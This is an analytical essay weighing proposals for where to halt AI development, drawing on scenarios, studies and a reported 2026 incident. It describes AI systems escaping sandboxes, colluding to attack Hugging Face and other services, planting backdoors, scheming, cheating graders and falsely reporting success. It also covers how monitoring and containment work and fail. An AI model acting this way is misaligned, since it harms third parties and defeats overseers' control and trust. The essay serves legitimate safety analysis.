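| Plateau (think tank) | Too little data and money | Useful agents that still make basic errors | Nobody |
| Big AI (think tank) | Nothing | – | – |
| Diplomacy (think tank) | An escaped AI, then a limit on releases | A general-purpose agent, then superhuman coders | Governments and companies |
| Arms Race (think tank) | A nuclear standoff, in one ending | AI that writes most software | The US and China, under threat of war |
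| Take-off (think tank) | A decision to reflect, in one ending | Superintelligence | People, with AI help |
| Slow Burn (UK) | Limits on compute, data and current designs | AI that writes nearly all code | Nobody |
| Open Frontier (UK) | A conflict that disrupts chip supplies | AI that writes nearly all code | Nobody |
| Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off (UK) | Nothing | – | – |
| Blog scenario to 2040 | Nothing | – | – |

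Nobody in these eleven scenarios chooses to stop at superhuman coding. Development slows near that level in several of them, but by accident or as a side effect of another decision.

### When progress gets harder

In the Plateau scenario, AI companies run short of high-quality training data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering tasks. Investors lose interest, and by late 2026 progress has nearly stalled. Progress has not actually plateaued in late 2026, but the scenario still shows how such a slowdown could end.

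In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes one last attempt, using five times the compute of any public model. In one ending the gains are modest, and people spend the next few years getting used to cheap coding assistants, research tools and AI companions. In the other, the new model can work reliably for long periods. A competitor matches it within four months and releases its own version for anyone to download. By December 2027 outsiders have removed that version's safeguards, and criminals are using it for automated hacking. A technical slowdown can give people time to prepare, but nobody controls how much time they get.

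The two British slowdowns begin after 2028 and result in more capable systems. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. It speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and people still have to step in occasionally. This is roughly the superhuman coder level. The scenarios also have AI struggling to produce new insights in 2030, but by the end of 2026 AI had already produced original results in mathematics that made this doubtful.

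The Government Office for Science gives its Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios the same score for capability, but Slow Burn gets 4 out of 5 for security and Open Frontier gets 2. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, anyone can download models nearly as good as the best private ones and remove their safeguards. Rogue AIs in that scenario have coordinated large numbers of copies, gathered resources and avoided shutdown. A slowdown at a given capability level can therefore be fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on who has the systems.

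Investors also cut their spending in both scenarios, leaving less money for safety research, which is a serious disadvantage compared with a planned hold. A long technical slowdown might even leave people less prepared for later advances. In its outlook for Slow Burn, the office warns that a later breakthrough, perhaps a new design that depends less on scale, could surprise institutions that had got used to slow progress.

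### After an escaped AI

In the Diplomacy scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the first slowdown follows an accident. FrontierAI releases Nova, a general-purpose agent, in September 2027. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve the company's security, Nova had secretly left itself backdoors into critical systems. When a user presses it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, Nova uses one to copy itself onto rented servers in several countries. The copies run scams and steal about $140,000 before the company and the US government shut them down.

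The president asks American companies to pause further deployments, and governments agree at a summit to fund alignment research together. By mid-2028, work on more capable AI has resumed in both the United States and China. Companies have better security by then and spend more on alignment, but AI is also starting to automate parts of AI research. Nova's escape is much clearer evidence than any OpenBrain has against Agent-4 before the vote in *AI 2027*, but the slowdown it causes lasts only a few months.

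The second slowdown begins in February 2029, when another American company, EthosAI, decides it can't safely release its newest model. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, but one success could help terrorists build a biological weapon. EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally, because people could lose control of an AI while it is still in training.

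Neither president is willing to stop research at home. They agree instead to bar companies from releasing more capable models to the public and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, the figure Aguirre proposed as a cap on all training. At about this time, companies already have superhuman coders whose research judgement matches that of junior scientists, so EthosAI has asked for something close to a deliberate stop at superhuman coding.

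In the worse ending, this distinction is disastrous for safety research. Private systems keep improving and stop reasoning in text that people can read. Academics and foreign safety institutes cannot use these systems, so they test their ideas on older models that may be too weak to hide deception. By mid-2031, FrontierAI can run tens of thousands of copies of a system that matches specialised scientists in most fields and thinks about fifty times as fast as a human. The US government approves a twelve-month trial of the system in secure data centres, and China follows within days.

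The better ending depends on researchers learning to detect deception in late 2029 and, about six months later, finding a reliable way to prevent scheming. Under a treaty signed in 2031, licensed companies may develop AI up to a set level of capability. Member countries review this ceiling every year and can raise it if a large majority agrees. It resembles the rising ceiling in Plan A, but governments introduce this one only after researchers have solved the main technical problems. Özcan and colleagues don't say how capable the AI at the first ceiling is.

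### Under threat of war

In the Arms Race scenario, China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028, and the United States refuses because it couldn't verify one. By then, AI writes most software, people mainly manage it and supply ideas, and forecasters expect superhuman systems before 2029. In one ending, China invades Taiwan. In the other, it blockades the island and threatens nuclear escalation, and both countries agree to pause some of their military AI programmes.

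This pause comes close to the point where AI could take over its own development, but nobody chose it for that reason. Each country suspects the other of hiding data centres. Developers have also learned to improve models with computing work that looks just like ordinary customer use, so governments restrict commercial AI as well. People lose much of the economic benefit and still fear secret projects.

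### When nobody slows down in time

In Big AI, the leading companies start to prioritize revenue and keeping users over raw capability, but their agents keep improving. In the think tank's Take-off scenario, two companies have almost fully automated their research by the summer of 2028, and superintelligent agents are publicly available in early 2029.

In one ending of Take-off, people choose to slow down in 2032 to work out what kind of future they want before going further. By then AIs run the economy and some pursue interests of their own, so people can slow down only if the AIs cooperate. In the other ending, AIs with conflicting goals seize power and agree to build a joint successor. They take six weeks to solve alignment before they build it.

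Three of the British scenarios have no slowdown either. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI does a large share of AI research, but shortages of compute and good data reduce the gains. In the British Take-Off, full automation leads to rapid self-improvement, and the leading AI hides its goals while people give it control of critical systems.

The blog scenario also reaches automated AI research, in 2028, but no sudden explosion follows. Experiments still need a lot of compute, and the AIs aren't vastly better than people at judging which ideas are promising. Governments pass laws to keep people involved in decisions, and in the mid-2030s India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban neural networks and robots, but development continues elsewhere. By 2040 people make almost no important decisions, though they never planned to hand them over.

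One reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030. The scenario's author denied this, replying that the AIs keep getting smarter but people hardly notice, because by then almost nothing in the economy is limited by a lack of intelligence.

### The case that AI is slow enough already

Some critics accept a version of that argument and conclude that nobody needs to choose a stopping point. People who see AI as a normal technology expect its effects to arrive only as fast as institutions can adopt it. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its staff before it can use a better model, which may take years however good the model is.

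The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that superintelligence would be as powerful as its opponents fear. In a reaction to *AI 2040* reproduced in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he said it seemed "so implausible to me that I'm not sure where to start". He sees "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and people like himself who don't. In his experience the disagreement is so intuitive that each side can hardly believe the other is serious.

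A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise *AI 2040* gave a more detailed argument. He thinks people shown today's AI test scores ten or twenty years ago would have imagined a transformed world, with AIs holding political power or at least doing most office work. That hasn't happened, and he suggests several possible reasons, including slow steps elsewhere in the economy and the difficulty of getting many clever agents to build on one another's work. He expects that in ten to twenty years, control of AI will matter about as much as control of the American or Chinese military does now.

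This would still be extremely fast by historical standards, and the consultant would prefer a slower handover to AI than the one in *AI 2040*. His argument therefore weakens the case for an emergency stop, but it does not show that nobody should slow down.

One reader replied that the gap between test scores and effects is smaller than it looks. AI systems can complete many coding tasks that take people hours, and AI companies earn roughly $100 billion a year from coding, about what someone might have predicted from that ability. An *AI 2040* author added that AI revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* forecast. He also thought the consultant had overlooked what is probably the most important effect, AI companies' use of their own systems to speed up AI research.

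### Lost benefits and lost leads

Even people who take the danger seriously may think a stop would give up too much. The Government Office for Science estimates that in Augmented Growth, where progress continues and people keep their jobs, the British economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. Patients also get better treatment in that scenario, and scientists make major discoveries. Slow Burn, by contrast, brings minimal growth. But faster AI doesn't guarantee these benefits. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad.

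*AI 2040* expects a slowdown to cost much less, because it predicts that AI will do much more. Growth of a third over ten years is about 3% a year, compared with about 85% in Plan A. If the British figure is more accurate, people would have much less growth to share during a hold, and governments would find it harder to keep public support.

The other common objection is that a stop would give a competitor the lead. *LessDoom* argued that a slowdown by the US alone carries this risk, but a joint slowdown might also favor one side. In *Slow Burn*, technical limits affect everyone, yet the American lead may still shrink because factories, energy and widespread use start to matter more than having the best model, and China is strong in all three. The US might therefore lose ground even under a treaty that both sides obeyed.

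Supporters of Plan A reply that the alternative is a race that neither country can safely win. The writer whose post reproduces Lee's reaction accepts that slowing down has real drawbacks, but rejects the idea that controls on computing power amount to authoritarian rule. He also thinks that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. The consultant doubts that the race is inevitable. He expects America's political parties to fear each other's use of AI, and China's leaders to fear instability, which could make both governments cautious without a treaty.

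### What would settle the disagreement

Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms can't settle whether AI development should stop at some point, because people who want a stop can expect slow adoption too. An AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for other institutions to adopt it. It would be more useful to observe how fast AI improves once AI systems do nearly all of that research.

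In the blog scenario, the need for experiments keeps progress fairly gradual after this point. A reader who did his own calculations expected superintelligence within a year. If AI had done nearly all of a leading company's research for two years and capability was still rising at about the old rate, the case for a stop would be much weaker. If the company was making a year's worth of ordinary progress every month, slow adoption elsewhere would give people little protection.

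That result might not persuade Lee, who doubts how much power superintelligence would bring. His test would be what such an AI could do in the physical world. The same reader expected a robot economy that could grow about as fast as grass within a year or two, while he thought the blog's author expected one that doubled about once a year for decades. People could observe the difference only after building superintelligence. Even the earlier test requires AI that can automate its own research, so a government that waited for the result would already have passed the stopping point that Scher and Aguirre recommend.

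## How much alignment research the held systems could do

Scher and his colleagues would stop before AI could do much alignment research, while Kokotajlo and Greenblatt would continue until it could do most of it. They disagree first of all about what that research would be worth. A rough way to estimate its value is to multiply five numbers:

*useful research = copies × speed × length of the hold × share of the work that goes to alignment × share of the results people can trust*

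The answer is in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is what a good human researcher does in a year.

### Counting researcher-years

The table multiplies the first four numbers. Its last column gives the share of the AIs' results that people would need to be able to trust for the AIs to match forty years of human research. Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain run 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at fifty times human speed. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed for a few years, and the table uses three. The field of 1,000 human researchers and the assumption that a tenth of the AIs work on alignment are only illustrations.

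| Who does the research | Length of the hold | Researcher-years on alignment | Share people must trust to match 40 human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 10 years | 10,000 | – |
| 1,000 humans | 40 years | 40,000 | – |
| 300,000 AIs at 50x | 2 months (OpenBrain's lead) | 250,000 | 16% |
| 300,000 AIs at 50x | 5 months (a Plan C pause) | 625,000 | 6% |
| A billion AIs at 100x | 3 years (Plan A) | 30 billion | About 1 in 750,000 |

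If these figures are right, people who prefer an early stop must think the trusted share is extremely low, and many of them do. In the AI Futures Project's announcement thread, the commenter who wanted to ban the publication of AI research called compute "basically useless" for the alignment work he values, such as MIRI's, and expected this to remain true for a few more decades. AIs run on compute, so he must expect almost nothing from them. Enhanced human researchers would raise the human total, but hardly by enough to close a gap this large.

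One in 750,000 would be implausible as an ordinary error rate and makes sense only if nobody can tell good results from bad ones. In that case, a million more results would not help. A wrong result can also do harm if it convinces people that a misaligned AI is safe. The last number could then effectively be negative, in which case adding more copies would make things worse.

The product also overstates what the AIs would achieve, because progress doesn't rise in proportion to labour. In two months, Agent-4 could do 250,000 researcher-years of alignment work, which would take the field's 1,000 human researchers 250 years. But Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress only fiftyfold, because it is short of chips. If alignment research sped up by the same factor, two months would be worth about eight years. Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less than that, and people can absorb only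 a limited amount of the research.

The commenter believes that the most important alignment work is theoretical and needs few experiments. If so, the shortage of chips matters less, because AIs that only have to think could use much more of their speed. That removes one of the best reasons for discounting AI labour, and the case for an early stop then depends almost entirely on whether the AIs can be trusted.

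### Why Kokotajlo wants years

Kokotajlo doubts that either a few months with expert AIs or a decade of purely human research would be enough to solve alignment. But if people used the decade to develop AIs that were as good as human researchers and actually aligned, he finds it plausible that a billion of them could solve the problem in a few years. He isn't sure, and says views vary widely on how hard the problem is.

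Kokotajlo's interviewer asked why companies couldn't just fix problems as they came up. An OpenAI model had recently broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test answers, and OpenAI would presumably learn from that. Kokotajlo replied that misaligned AIs may hide the most dangerous failures, so developers lack the fast, reliable feedback that engineers usually depend on.

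Kokotajlo also expects repeated halts and restarts to add up, since developers may switch to a fundamentally new kind of AI several times. An aligned AI may need more compute, and therefore a longer training run, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

Finally, he appeals to common sense. People have never made a mind that is smarter than they are and shares their values, and most things take more than three months. This is the weakest part of the argument. AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would do 25 years' worth of thinking in three months, so the length of human projects is a poor guide to what they could do.

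The need to train new models is a better reason, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run by much. Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's chips. Three months would leave room for four such runs, with no time between them to study the results, and a five-year hold for more than eighty. If researchers have to train a large model, find out what went wrong and try again more than a few times, a pause of a few months won't be enough, however many copies they have. This counts against Plan C and *AI 2027*'s slowdown much more than against Plan A.

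Plan A doesn't get the full benefit of its hold either, because trustworthy AIs arrive late. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that companies come under pressure in 2033 to train truth-seeking AIs, but AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037. If people can't rely on the AIs before then, they have about three years of trusted research before superintelligence in 2040. That is roughly the "few years" Kokotajlo thinks might be enough, but it leaves little margin.

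### Fast thinking and slow learning

A commenter on Tom Davidson's post about Plan A questioned speed, the second number in the product. Today's language models develop their deepest new skills through reinforcement learning, by attempting many tasks that a program can grade. This happens while a company trains its next model, which takes months. A model already in use can keep notes, but the notes don't give it deep skills. For example, it can't learn to play chess well by reading its own notes about chess.

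If research often requires new skills of this kind, thinking faster doesn't help much. Suppose a project is half thinking and half learning. AIs that think 100 times as fast as people but learn no faster would finish it only about twice as fast. Even if learning were just a tenth of the project, they would finish it only about nine times as fast. The commenter suspected that AIs might learn new skills more slowly than people.

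At twice human speed, Kokotajlo's billion AIs would still do 600 million researcher-years of alignment work in three years. But they would have only six years, instead of 300, for each idea to build on the last. If alignment takes a long series of discoveries, the number of copies can't make up for the shorter time.

Others have similar doubts about how AIs learn. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* calls it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build human-level AI.

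Kokotajlo considers this inefficiency the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier to AI progress. But he thinks it matters less for AI research, because companies can generate huge amounts of training data for that work. His argument is good for coding and experiments, which programs can grade, but weaker for alignment, where nobody can reliably grade the most important judgements.

Another reader replied to the commenter that current models might already be good enough at technical reasoning to fix the problem themselves, by designing a successor that learns better or building better tools around the existing model. *AI 2027* assumes something like this. Agent-3's many copies improve the way AIs learn, until Agent-4 needs only about 4,000 times as much compute as a human brain to learn the same skills. The commenter countered that slow-learning AIs would also be slow to work out how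 to learn faster, so people might find the answer just as soon.

The objection matters less in a long hold. Over five or ten years, researchers could retrain their AIs many times, as long as the agreement let them add skills without raising general capability. In a pause of a few months, they could retrain them only once or twice. An AI that couldn't pick up new skills would also struggle to qualify as a top expert at nearly all cognitive work, so under Plan A the problem might mainly delay the hold. If a company following Plan C had AIs that learned slowly, they could spend much of the pause learning skills they were supposed to be using.

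### Whether the AIs must already be aligned

Kokotajlo's estimate is for AIs that are already aligned and aren't deceiving anyone. This looks circular, because people would need aligned AIs to solve alignment.

Using AIs for alignment research isn't completely circular, because they don't have to meet the standard they are trying to reach. An expert-level AI only has to be honest about its research under conditions people can test, whereas the goal is a superintelligence that stays aligned even under conditions they can't test. People can also learn from an AI they don't trust if they can check its results, as OpenBrain's researchers do when they recover Agent-4's hidden work on interpretability. When they can't check the results, they have to trust the AI, and the approach becomes circular again.

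In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3. The copies can set up experiments very quickly, but nobody can rely on them to tell a real solution from one that only looks good, so almost everything depends on the human researchers' judgement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors partly blame the company's situation on its earlier decision to trust Agent-3's research too much.

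Agent-4 plots against its makers, but AIs could also mislead people without meaning to. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AIs helps to align the next and to estimate how likely it is to be scheming. They argue that even if the AIs aren't scheming, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

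They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. One is deciding what a test shows. Developers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about what the powerful AI would do in that position.

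Another such task is combining the evidence from different tests. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a scheming AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. A company that wrongly treats the tests as independent will be far too confident, even though each test may be sound.

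People make mistakes like these too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the AIs' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model share blind spots, and may make mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, an AI might give a file a name that lets the model being tested recognize a test for scheming. Some solutions may also rest on arguments that no human can follow.

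Science usually recovers from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover the error only after a dangerous AI is in use.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the five numbers in the product aren't independent. More copies produce more evidence, but the copies share their errors, and the growing volume makes those errors harder to find. A billion AIs might then contribute little more than a few thousand would. This is the best available argument for giving the last number the very low value that an early stop requires. But it doesn't show that the number has to stay low, and people could try to raise it during a hold of several years.

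### Problems with answers that people can check

Research by AI systems can be very valuable when trust isn't a problem, as in mathematics. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A program such as Lean can check a proof line by line, so people don't need to trust the AI that found it. Bowkis and colleagues note that without such a check, AIs also write convincing but false proofs.

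This is good evidence that AIs can do original research, and it weakens the objection that they learn too slowly to go beyond what people already know. It favours a later stop if alignment turns out to be largely mathematical, as it does in the last stage of Kokotajlo's plan. But Lean can confirm only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so people would still have to decide whether the theorem's definition of a safe AI was right.

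Progress on some alignment problems can also be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave one such problem to a team of nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

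Two of the researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another good one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it made no measurable difference. They suspect they applied it poorly.

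The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them ignore the weak teacher. They also found some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers could recognise this as cheating because they knew what the task was meant to measure.

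Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test in August 2026 (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour. The agents saw their scores on three to five tests but not the questions, and the researchers kept another test secret to check whether the improvements were real.

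The agents' best methods improved results on the secret test for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the humans $150.

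The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more revealing result is that the agents did about equally well with and without a human idea to start from. For problems like these, they may no longer need people to suggest what to try.

Both studies used AIs that were still well short of automating AI research, and AIs like these would stay in use after a halt that left existing models running. Kokotajlo worries that stopping at a much lower level would leave researchers with too little help. For problems people can measure, the studies weaken that worry and so support an early stop.

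A further experiment gives some support to the later stops, which rely on each generation of AIs to align a slightly more capable one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

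That is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were close in capability. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve scores on the same automated audit that produced the 65%, so the improvement may be smaller in other situations. The researchers didn't test whether the gains would survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the test in their training data or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. They warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could do much more damage.

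### Problems without such answers

There is much less evidence of progress on alignment questions that have no score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes the August study, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Agents can't work on a failure this way until someone has noticed it and built a test for it. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

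Current AIs also behave worse when their work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that exaggerate their achievements, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to grade. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

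People can still catch many of these errors, and a better model might make fewer of them. But they occur in the kind of work that would be needed most during a hold. For now, this evidence counts against any plan that gives people only a few months to decide which results to believe.

Tools for automating research don't always save researchers time, either. In October 2026, Arcadia Impact's alignment team reported in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* that the system it had built to speed up its own work hadn't been valuable for that purpose, though it had been useful for finding ways in which automated alignment research goes wrong. One team's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that success on a fixed test may not make ordinary research much faster.

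Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AIs reliable at judgements that people can't check. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can directly test whether it has. Or they could divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but existing methods have no good way to combine the smaller judgements when their errors are related. People would have to make progress on at least one of these problems before they could rely on the rest of the AIs' research, and that could easily take all of a five-month pause.

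## What could go wrong during a hold

People have to live with the held systems throughout the alignment research, and those systems could do harm. Chips also accumulate as the hold goes on, and political support may fade, so if the hold breaks down, the race that follows could be much faster than the one it interrupted.

### Misaligned systems at each level

Supporters of the different stopping points expect different things from the AIs they would keep running.

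| Stopping point | What its supporters expect of the held systems | What would protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Before automated research (Scher and colleagues) | Not yet dangerous enough to need much containment | Nobody builds anything stronger |
| Top-expert level (Plan A) | Probably misaligned at first, but not fully hostile | Guarded data centres and constant monitoring |
| Minimum-handoff level (Plan C) | Possibly scheming, and able to do serious damage | One company's own monitoring, for a few months |
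| After a superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | Agent-4 is scheming; Safer-1, which replaces it, is misaligned but can't easily plot unnoticed | A return to weaker AIs with readable reasoning |

Plan A depends on containment for the longest time. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to send out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Guards search for USB drives on everyone who enters or leaves. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the held AIs do and report anything suspicious to people. Developers also deliberately create misaligned AIs, under tight control, to find out how well they can hack or manipulate people, and then make sure those abilities aren't enough to escape. If an AI came close to escaping anyway, people would be ready to trade with it instead of treating it as an outright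 enemy.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he considers this problem solvable at human level, where experts can still judge what the AIs do. Teams can keep training other AIs to attack the monitoring until the attacks fail. But he says this gives confidence only about the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Guarding data centres also gives less protection than it seems to in a world where AIs do most of the work in America by 2036–37, because a misaligned AI could do a lot of harm through its ordinary job without escaping.

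A company following Plan C would need similar protections, but would have to build them alone and in a hurry. Its monitors would probably be its own AIs, which may share the faults of the ones they watch.

A hold also gives a scheming AI time to work. A reader commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalled that Agent-4 in *AI 2027* needs only about two months, or ten years of its own thinking, to make a successor that is loyal to it. People holding such an AI would have to keep it from doing this kind of work in secret throughout the hold, which lasts about five years in Plan A.

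### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models well below all the later stopping points broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked other companies. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and gave them 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and then a way onto the internet.

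The scale of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, surprised the people who investigated it. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed large teams, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board in under a week. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first public statement that the agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on services other than Hugging Face.

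Cotra and her fellow investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool an automated grader. OpenAI had first thought they were after the answers to the test, but the agents already had a trick for producing those. They believed the grader would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

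People were slow to notice what the agents were doing. One OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't know about the message board. They accidentally wiped it while repairing the service, then restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When an alert reached OpenAI's security team on 19 July, agents were gaining full control of one of the company's research clusters.

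OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers may have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI down.

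Kokotajlo considers the incident more egregious than anything *AI 2027* depicted for 2026. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Her more definite forecast is that by early 2027 the best agents will probably be capable of running a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and might gradually take over its AI development.

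Scher and his colleagues would leave existing models in use during a halt. If an early halt began now, models like these would keep running for decades. Such models couldn't take over the world by themselves, but they clearly need containing.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether careful containment would work, because OpenAI had switched much of it off. The models ran without the protections that customers' versions have. In later tests, OpenAI found that its usual setup for ChatGPT could make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems. It also found that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these tests with hindsight, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide from people. Still, the results are evidence that monitoring can work on models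 whose reasoning is readable. A company in a race has reasons not to turn monitoring on, so the incident counts more against Plan C than against Plan A.

It does raise a problem for both, because AIs can't be relied on to monitor other AIs if they start working together. Here, agents with separate tasks did so, sometimes at the cost of their own results. One agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. Two different OpenAI models were involved, so using a different model as the monitor may not be enough to prevent this. Plan A's monitors would come from rival companies and countries, which should help, but nobody has tested that at close to the scenario's scale.

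An escaped AI might also survive the start of a hold. Three or four of the about 100 role-playing exercises that Kokotajlo's team has run ended in much the same position. Governments had shut down most data centres after an AI escaped, and were working out how to continue safely. One or both of the great powers had a small secret project, and the escaped AI was moving between groups of laptops to avoid the police. It had too little compute to do serious research, but Kokotajlo says he would never bet too heavily against it because it would be the smartest mind on the planet.

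### A faster explosion later

Tom Davidson thinks Plan A makes the world more dangerous every year it lasts, even if the held systems never misbehave. He compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The deal stops AI from improving its own software just before an intelligence explosion would begin, but the world keeps building data centres. If the deal fails, the explosion happens on far more chips.

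In his Forethought post, Davidson takes his figures from the *AI 2040* authors themselves. They have compute growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about fivefold) from 2030 until the start of 2034, and then by 0.1 to 0.3 a year, for which he uses 0.2. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. This gives:

- 2030 to 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100 times as much compute.
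- 2033 to 2040: 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly another 100 times.

The authors also estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so two tenfold increases make it about 25 (5²) times as fast, and four make it about 625 (5⁴) times as fast.

| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
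|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1x | 1x | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100x | 25x | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 625x | About 14 hours |

Better software also accumulates during a hold. A country that broke the deal could immediately adopt all the published algorithms that governments had judged too dangerous to use. More companies and countries would have enough chips to try to build superintelligence. If any of them could reach it within a week, each would have a reason to go first, and the fear of this could itself bring down the deal.

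How much this raises the risk depends on how high the risk already was. As Davidson points out, if an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly add to the danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A would have created the problem it was meant to prevent.

One reader objected that a year of research can't fit into a day, because research needs more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, researchers have to wait a week, however many chips they own. They might find ways around most such delays, but they would have to find nearly all of these workarounds immediately and get them right the first time.

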